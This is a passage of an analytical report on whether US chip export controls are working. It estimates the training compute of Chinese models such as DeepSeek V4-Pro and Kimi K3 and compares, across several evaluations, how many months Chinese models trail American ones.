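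### DeepSeek V4-Pro, worked through

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion for each token, and that DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, pre-training took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The factor of six leaves out some of the compute used to compare tokens with one another. Assuming it is off by up to 20% in either direction, pre-training took between 0.8 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other subjects and merged them into one. If that work took as much compute as pre-training, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

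Converting FLOP into chips adds more uncertainty. At 25% utilisation, a final training run of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 5,000 H800s running for 90 days. The number falls to 3,600 at 35% and rises to 8,400 at 15%. Even 8,400 H800s would be only 0.3% of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute available to Chinese firms. A single cluster at the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access, about 760 H100s, would take around 20 months to complete the same run.

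### Kimi K3 and the trouble with counting parameters

The start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 divides most of them among 896 groups, called experts, and uses 16 for each token (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). The model card lists 104 billion active parameters per token.

Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3 does not give the number of training tokens, and neither do two detailed summaries of the technical report, arxiviq's *Kimi K3* and genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The estimate of K3's training compute therefore relies on a guess at that number. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot pre-trained the previous model on 15.5 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used between 15.5 trillion and 50 trillion for K3, pre-training took about 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have needed about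 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
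| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 15.5 to 50 trillion (assumed) | 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ |

Total parameters are a poor guide to training compute. K2 has almost four times as many as V4-Flash, but its pre-training took only about 20% more compute, because V4-Flash was trained on twice as many tokens. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) points out that K3 is larger than the original GPT-4, which had 1.8 trillion parameters, and repeats a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has 10 trillion. Without the models' active parameters and token counts, neither comparison shows which model took more compute to train.

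Raw FLOP is also an imperfect measure. Moonshot claims that K3's design uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. If so, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the newer design would be equivalent to 5 × 10²⁵ with the older one.

### The American runs and the ratio

GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if 25,000 A100s ran for 90 days at 25% utilisation. V4-Pro and K3 therefore used roughly as much training compute as GPT-4 did four years earlier.

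The first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025. The largest in Epoch AI's published summary is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six.

The next table pairs American training runs with well-documented Chinese ones. The Chinese model for 2022 is GLM-130B, which researchers at Tsinghua University trained on about 400 billion tokens with all 130 billion parameters active.

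| Date | American run (FLOP) | Chinese run (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4, 1.5 × 10²⁵ | GLM-130B, 3 × 10²³ | about 50 |
| December 2024 | No known run above 10²⁶ | DeepSeek V3, 3.3 × 10²⁴ | under 30 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | Kimi K2, 3 × 10²⁴ | about 170 |
| July 2026, if Grok 4 was still the largest | 5 × 10²⁶ | Kimi K3, 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ | 16 to 50 |
| July 2026, if American runs kept to the trend | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | Kimi K3, 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ | 80 to 260 |

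These figures don't show that the ratio has steadily risen or fallen since 2022. The 2025 figure is probably too high, because Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 seems to include reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks), while the figure for K2 covers only pre-training. ByteDance and Alibaba may also have trained larger models without publishing the details.

The main unknown for 2026 is whether American developers have used their largest data centres for a single huge training run. These could support much larger runs than Grok 4's. Epoch's summary lists a site that Amazon built for Anthropic with computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100s, which could do 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 25% utilisation, and Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site doubles every seven months. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that American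 developers put a lot of compute into experiments and better training methods instead, and that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A Chinese run as large as Grok 4's would therefore not necessarily produce a model as good as the best American one.

Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up Epoch's estimates by country and finds that the United States and China account for almost all frontier training compute. But these totals also leave out models whose compute nobody can estimate, and the models that developers disclose least about may be among the largest.

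### The chips behind V4 and K3

Press reports differ on which chips DeepSeek used for V4. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Tom's Hardware wrote that this let V4 avoid Nvidia's supply chain entirely.

DeepSeek claims much less in its own paper. It says it "validated" one technique, which overlaps calculation with communication between chips, on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. The speed-ups it reports are for inference, including the inference that reinforcement learning requires. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) describes the disclosure in the same limited way, as a first joint "hardware validation framework". Huawei made a claim in between, that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, while DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia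 chips (The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters).

If Huawei is right, its chips did at most about a fifth of the pre-training for the two V4 models, since V4-Flash took 2.5 × 10²⁴ of the combined 12.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek's paper suggests that Nvidia chips did most of the remaining work. To make training repeatable, DeepSeek gave each "SM" (streaming multiprocessor, a processing unit inside an Nvidia chip) its own memory buffer for the step that calculates how to adjust the parameters, which happens only in training. DeepSeek also checked its code against versions written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. This is good evidence that its training software ran on Nvidia chips, though it doesn't show which Nvidia chips DeepSeek used or how it got them. An unnamed Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in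 China on Nvidia's most advanced chips despite the controls, but Reuters could not learn how the official knew.

Researchers have since used Huawei hardware for post-training, which adjusts a model after pre-training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training V4 models on a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips. Pre-training a large model is a harder test of the hardware because thousands of chips must work together for weeks or months.

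Moonshot disclosed even less about K3. InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained K2 on H800s, but the K3 launch post does not name the training chips. The post does mention Nvidia hardware in a test of how well K3 could speed up chip software. In July it named the H200 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). By August Moonshot had changed this to "NVIDIA Hopper GPUs", a family that includes the H100, H800, H20 and H200, and had added footnotes saying that it ran some tests on H20s.

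The edit could have been made to obscure which chips Moonshot has, or to correct the text if the tests used several kinds. Having H200s would not show that Moonshot broke the rules, because BIS had been able to license that chip since January and Moonshot could have rented some abroad. It also would not show which chips were used to train K3.

### What a final run leaves out

The final training run uses a small part of the compute needed to develop a model. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total R&D spending on compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their spending to list shares in Hong Kong.

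| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Part spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, failed jobs, synthetic data (training examples that models write) and unreleased models. By these shares, developing a model costs between four and ten times as much as its final run. For V4-Pro, that would be equivalent to using 22,000 to 52,000 H800s for the same 90 days. The multiple would be smaller if measured in FLOP, because experiments use chips less efficiently than a big run does.

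Reinforcement learning also makes the parameter method less reliable. Moonshot trained nine specialist "teacher" models for K3 and created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated computer environments), many of them for the models to practise in. A count of pre-training tokens includes none of this work. Reinforcement learning also leaves chips idle more of the time. Denain and Wu put its utilisation at 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, so it can occupy several times as many chips as pre-training for the same number of FLOP.

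Developers behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

The controls probably hurt most by limiting total compute. OpenAI's R&D budget was 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's. Epoch AI also found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. OpenAI's compute supply grew from 386,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 2025 figure is about 60% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese firms combined.

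### Runs that would count against the controls

If the controls are meant to give America a large lead, a documented Chinese training run as large as the biggest American one of the same date would be strong evidence that they are failing, provided the developer still had enough chips for experiments and users. Matching Grok 4's training run would take about 260,000 H100s for 90 days at 25% utilisation, which is a quarter of the compute that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese firms rent abroad. A run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take 1.3 million H100s under the same assumptions, or nearly half of Chinese firms' total compute.

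A large training run entirely on Chinese chips would undermine the controls in a different way, because it would mean a Chinese developer no longer needed Nvidia for its most demanding work. It would also defeat the aim of keeping China dependent on American technology.

If Huawei's 910C performs at 60% of an H100, as DeepSeek measured, a training run the size of V4-Pro's would need about 8,400 910Cs for 90 days. ChinaTalk counts 650,000 of them, so the number of chips doesn't prevent such a run. Completing one on 910Cs would mainly show that Huawei's hardware and software can work reliably for months.

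A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be stronger evidence about chip supply. It would need about 87,000 Ascend 910Cs for 90 days, which is roughly the full capacity of Huawei's flagship campus at Horinger. (Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which must have at least the 700,000 H100 equivalents of the earlier record holder, so Horinger has at least 49,000.) Even such a run would not show that China could keep up, since Epoch AI and McGuire both expect Huawei's output to fall further behind Nvidia's. Analysts would also have to check whether SMIC or TSMC made the dies.

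### Why the figures are missing

American developers publish less about their models than Chinese developers do. Epoch AI's table of leading models lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but has no figure for its training compute. Chinese developers still release parameter counts, which anyone can check when the weights are open. Token counts and the chips used for training cannot be checked this way, and Moonshot gave neither in its launch post for K3.

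Companies also have reasons to mislead. A Chinese developer that discloses smuggled chips risks investigation and the loss of its suppliers, and since November 2026 a developer that rents a large cluster abroad has had a similar reason to keep quiet. Huawei gains customers when people believe a famous model ran on its chips, and DeepSeek may gain favour in Beijing. Claims to have used domestic chips therefore deserve more doubt than admissions of using Nvidia's.

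Secrecy makes it harder to explain how small Chinese training runs produce strong models. DeepSeek says V4 is only three to six months behind the best American models on reasoning tests, although its pre-training took about a fiftieth of the compute that Epoch estimates for Grok 4. Chinese developers may be very efficient, or they may have used more compute than they disclosed. Days before Moonshot released Kimi K3, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Afterwards its founder, Dylan Patel, credited Moonshot's small, talented team with making up for much of the shortage, but he also noted how easily Chinese firms could rent chips abroad (The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*).

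Denain and Wu consider financial filings the best source so far and expect more data if OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic list their shares. Filings also have gaps. Z.ai's figure covers the computing services it bought from others but not hardware it owns, so a company reporting this way could own a cluster of restricted chips that never appeared in its published R&D compute.

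## Tests of how far Chinese models trail American ones

The largest known American training runs used many times more compute than the largest Chinese ones, yet estimates of how far Chinese models trail range from about six weeks to more than eight months. Estimates sometimes differ even for the same model, because testers choose different tasks, put different amounts of effort into getting good results, and convert results into months in different ways.

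Tests can measure either a score gap (the difference between two models' scores on the same tasks) or a time lag (the number of months since an American model first reached the level of the best Chinese one). Predicting how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model is much less certain than measuring this lag.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department like BIS, tests AI models for the US government. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek's V4-Pro on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in five fields. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. The table compares V4 with GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the test.

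| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
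| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |

V4 is close behind on six benchmarks and far behind on three. Two of those three use held-out tasks, which developers could not have trained on. CAISI has not published the tasks in PortBench, its benchmark in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles private, although a few outside organisations may have seen them. The third benchmark, a collection of hacking challenges called CTF-Archive-Diamond, is public, but DeepSeek had not reported a score on it, and CAISI estimated V4's score from a subset of the tasks.

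The lag appeared much shorter on the benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose. There, V4 roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only about two months older.

CAISI also compared V4's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability. Counting only tasks that both models solved, V4 cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

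### What 460 points means

CAISI turned these results into a single score per model with item response theory, a method from exam design. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), then equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities.

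CAISI scored models on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times V4's. (In later reports, CAISI equates 400 points with a factor of ten, which would make the ratio 14.) Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the gap is probably between 420 and 500 points and the odds ratio between 10 and 16.

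The gap matters most on tasks that are hard for V4. When V4 has a 10% chance of success, GPT-5.5 has about 58%. When V4 has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 has 93%, and when V4 has a 90% chance, GPT-5.5 has 99%.

The factor of 12 does not apply to average scores on whole benchmarks. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, V4 scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, which correspond to odds of about 0.5 and 2.4, a ratio of 5. On SWE-Bench Verified the ratio is only 1.5. The ratios are smaller because most benchmarks include many tasks that both models solve or both fail, along with the ones that separate them.

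### Objections to the private benchmarks

Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, so they cannot tell whether its tasks are fair or its grading is right. CAISI is also not a neutral party, because it belongs to the department that writes the chip controls.

The weighting is another problem. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight and split that weight equally among the field's benchmarks. In the table, cyber and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each and software has two, so V4's three worst results make up half of the total. If CAISI had treated abstract reasoning as part of mathematics, V4's measured gap would have been smaller.

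Private tasks may also be less well hidden from American companies than from Chinese ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the agency ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services. An American company could in principle have recorded the questions and trained on them.

CAISI has good replies to some of these criticisms. It committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 did badly. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. The mathematics tests also make the weighting easier to defend, because both models score 96% on PUMaC, which is too close to the maximum for that test to separate them.

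The pattern also appeared with other Chinese models. Z.ai said its June 2026 model, GLM-5.2, fell between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench against 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Gaps also appear on public tests, so test secrecy does not explain all of them. In late 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark, 93% to 92%, but solved only 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 74%.

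A Chinese model can also do well on a private test. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 1,543 on AA-Briefcase, a fully private set of office tasks such as producing spreadsheets from thousands of input files, second only to Anthropic's Fable 5 at 1,574. K3 took almost an hour per task on average, though, and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. The measured lag depends as much on the kind of task as on whether developers could have seen it, and the larger lags that CAISI finds come mostly from hacking, unfamiliar puzzles and long programming jobs.

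### Epoch's index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also uses item response theory, but it draws on many more benchmarks and estimates how sharply each one separates strong models from weak ones. CAISI's simpler version treats all tasks as equally good at this. The ECI has no maximum score, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very good in its own field.

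According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI has also found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. This is roughly the gap between China and the United States, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In April 2026 the open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, slightly above the 150.2 of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max.

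A lag of four months is compatible with a gap of 8 points because the American frontier moved in jumps. It stood at about 150 in mid-November 2025 and reached 157.7 with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, so a model could be less than four months late and still be almost 8 points behind. Four months seems short because 8 points is also about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

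### Arena votes and the 2.7% gap

Stanford University's yearly AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The number comes from Arena, a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 was about 39 points behind.

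Arena's scores work like chess ratings. A model that leads another by d points should win a share of votes equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). For a 39-point lead, that is about 56%, compared with 50% for equal models.

The percentage has no clear meaning because Arena's scale has no true zero. Only differences between scores affect the predicted votes, so the site could add 1,000 points to every model's score without changing those predictions. The same 39-point gap would then be 1.6%, while subtracting 1,000 points instead would make it 8.4%.

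The AI Index's figures also show the gap widening. In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4%, or about 6 points, which corresponds to R1 winning 49% of votes between the two. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* reported a gap of "around 3 percent, the lowest on record". If that figure uses the same scale, it was not a record low, because both of the AI Index's figures were smaller.

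A 56% win rate and odds 12 times higher can both be right. People on Arena mostly ask questions that either model can answer well, and then vote on style or taste. CAISI's hardest tasks have a correct solution, which V4 often failed to find.

### Cyber tests of open-weight models

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the lag in hacking ability, a field where some developers publish no results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher, with five attempts per task. It also tested them on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attack on the network takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

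On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one five months older. On the network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyber even when new. UK AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed to four to seven months, from the six to ten months its internal tests had found in 2025.

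In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) interprets the larger gap on the simulated network as a sign that open-weight models can be "superficially quite strong" but generalise less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. UK AISI is more cautious because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model can stall either when it cannot carry out one step or when it loses track of a long plan.

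UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 a week after its announcement. The main test in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was ExploitBench, which measures how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
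| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench flaws turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the ExploitBench score for the American models and the zero for GLM-5.2, and suggests distillation as one explanation for K3's weakness in this field. K3 scored zero in 41 attempts, and a model with a true success rate above about 7% would probably have succeeded at least once.

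K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3. The score gap is large enough that these limits probably do not change the ranking.

### Results since August 2026

GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, narrowed the gap in cyber capabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, reports that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. It also quotes a CAISI assessment from September that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of Chinese models, but Epoch AI's researchers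 confirmed part of the finding. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in a closed test GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from published security fixes, but failed to do the same to Chrome.

GLM-5.3 can share an ability with Mythos Preview without being equal to it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined several cyber benchmarks and found that GLM-5.3 matched the level closed frontier models had reached six to seven months earlier.

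Coding results were more favourable to Chinese models. KrASIA, a business news site, reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an outside test of difficult software projects, with an average rank of 4.50 against Fable 5's 2.88. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind overall, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

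American developers then moved further ahead. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 169 on Epoch's index, and on 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Bogaart and colleagues note that this is more than the earlier trend predicted, but call it just one data point.

Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the model had matched a closed American model within 93 days on one index but trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The two results are compatible because the time to match an American model is the lag behind the frontier only if that model was the best available when it came out.

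### Why the lags differ

The estimates for four Chinese models show how much the choice of test matters.

| Chinese model | Test | Source | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek reported | CAISI | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | UK AISI | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network attack | UK AISI | more than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | CAISI | about 8 |
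| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | UK AISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | CAISI | about 6 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | scaling01 | about 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch's index | scaling01 | about 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | Barry | 6 to 7 |

**Choice of benchmarks.** Moonshot AI claims "frontier performance across coding, knowledge work, and reasoning" in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. It published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 test vision or agentic work, and none covers cyber, biology, long documents or serious mathematics. When Epoch AI ran its own difficult mathematics benchmark, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

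The Artificial Analysis index has a similar bias, since agentic work and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight. The index is a fair guide to everyday usefulness, and K3 placed third. Epoch's index gives more weight to hard benchmarks, where K3 was weaker, so its estimate of the lag is more than three times as long.

A benchmark's age can also affect the measured gap. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to measure all past models with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is the product of a particular era. Once the leading models approach 100% on a benchmark, trailing models can close the gap on it while remaining almost as far behind on harder work.

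A model's score depends partly on how much effort testers put into drawing out its ability, including the instructions they give it, the software around it and the number of tokens it may use. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a special prompt from Z.ai. UK AISI did no special tuning for open-weight models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. For the cyber tests, CAISI and UK AISI also used American models with some safeguards switched off, which raises those models' scores above what ordinary users would see. Fixed token limits may also disadvantage Chinese models, because scaling01 finds that K3 reasons less efficiently than American models. These effects are probably too small to explain a 39-point difference on hacking challenges, but they could easily change the estimated lag by a month or two.

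**Turning scores into months.** Models rarely have identical scores, so an analyst has to compare the Chinese model with the American model just above or just below it, or fit a trend line to each country's scores. On Epoch's index, K3 trails by 4.4 to 5.3 months using the neighbouring models and by 6.1 months using the trend lines.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, and is at a low point on the day of a Chinese release. CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind in April 2026. If no better Chinese model had come out by mid-June, the lag would have grown to ten months, because GPT-5, the American model V4 roughly matched, was then ten months old. But on 16 June Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI considers about as good as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and the lag fell to six months.

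### American models that nobody outside can use

Most estimates compare publicly available models, but American developers sometimes keep a strong model to themselves for months. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek's R1 was about 3 points behind o1, the best American model on general release when R1 came out in January 2025. R1 was about 7 points behind the version of o3 that OpenAI later released, which may differ from the one OpenAI had in January.

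In a more recent example, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected outside organisations could use it from April. The public got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, only on 9 June. If a Chinese model matches Fable 5, its lag will be about two months longer counted from April than from June, and about three and a half months longer counted from February.

Counting only models on general release hid an especially large part of the gap in cyber. On CAISI's version of ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, the best generally released American model in the comparison scored 41%, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Including Mythos Preview almost doubles GLM-5.2's gap.

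Counting the withheld model Mythos Preview does not change the five-month estimate, because public American models had passed K3's level on Epoch's index in February and March. It does change how far ahead of K3 the frontier was in ability and how long Chinese developers would need to reach it. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. scaling01 guesses that American developers spend about a month longer on safety testing, which would add about a month to the lag.

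### A constant lag can be a growing gap

How much less capable Chinese models are depends on both their lag in months and how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI reports that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before that. A seven-month lag therefore equals about 3.5 points at the earlier rate and about 8 points at the newer one.

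According to scaling01's estimate, the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a Chinese model eight months behind the best American model can handle tasks a quarter as long. If the American limit is 8 hours, the Chinese limit is 2. A year later the limits would be 64 and 16 hours, so the difference would have grown from 6 hours to 48 even though the lag and the ratio stayed the same. If the doubling time shortened to three months and the lag stayed at eight, the ratio would grow too, from four to more than six.

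Epoch's scores at different dates are consistent with a widening gap, until K3.

| Date | Best Chinese model (score) | Best public American model (score) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (139) | o1 (143) | 3 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (148) | GPT-5.2 Pro (154) | 6 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (152) | GPT-5.5 Pro (159) | 8 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (about 156) | Fable 5 (160) | about 4 |

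The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores, and the K3 score is scaling01's preliminary estimate. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so a change of 2 or 3 points in the gap could be noise. The American frontier rose from 160 to 174 in the five months to November, a gain that would have taken a year at the earlier rate. K3 was then 18 points behind, but it was no longer China's newest model.

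### The pattern that would count against the controls

If the controls are meant to preserve a large American lead, the strongest evidence of failure would be a lag that stays below three months for a year or more, even just before each Chinese release, when it is longest. The lag would have to be that short on held-out tests in several fields, including cyber and long programming tasks, where V4 and K3 were weakest. The gap in points would also have to be small, since a model three months behind can score much lower when the frontier is moving fast. The evidence would be more convincing if the pattern held for several developers, because one company might have unusual talent or access to chips that the others lack.

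If the average lag of seven months on Epoch's index holds, a Chinese model should reach Fable 5.2's score of 174 around June 2027. A Chinese model that got there by early February would be only three months behind. An earlier test is when a Chinese model reaches 161, Mythos Preview's estimated score. In July, the trend for Chinese models pointed to March 2027, with a 90% range starting on 28 December 2026, so reaching 161 before that range would mean Chinese progress had sped up.

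A single strong release cannot establish this pattern. When K3 came out, it was about six weeks behind on the Artificial Analysis index, and some commentators took it as proof that China had caught up. A week later, the joint cyber tests found a wide gap, and within four months American developers had released much stronger models. One release with a long lag, such as V4, is equally poor evidence that the controls work, and even a steady lag could have other causes.

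For the controls' military aim, a Chinese model's absolute ability matters more than its lag behind American models. If a model can break into a widely used browser for about $1,000, the Chinese military can use it whether the best American model is two months ahead or eight. GLM-5.3 is therefore stronger evidence that the controls are failing at their military aim than that they are failing to maintain a large American lead, provided that they could have prevented the model's development.

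## Whether efficiency and distillation can replace chips

Chinese developers could make up for missing chips by getting more capability from each chip they have, or by training on the outputs of stronger American models. If either method worked well enough, a chip shortage would no longer hold Chinese models back, and the controls would fail even with perfect enforcement. Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed American models by six weeks to five months, depending on the test, although its pre-training probably took a sixteenth to a fiftieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

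### Effective compute

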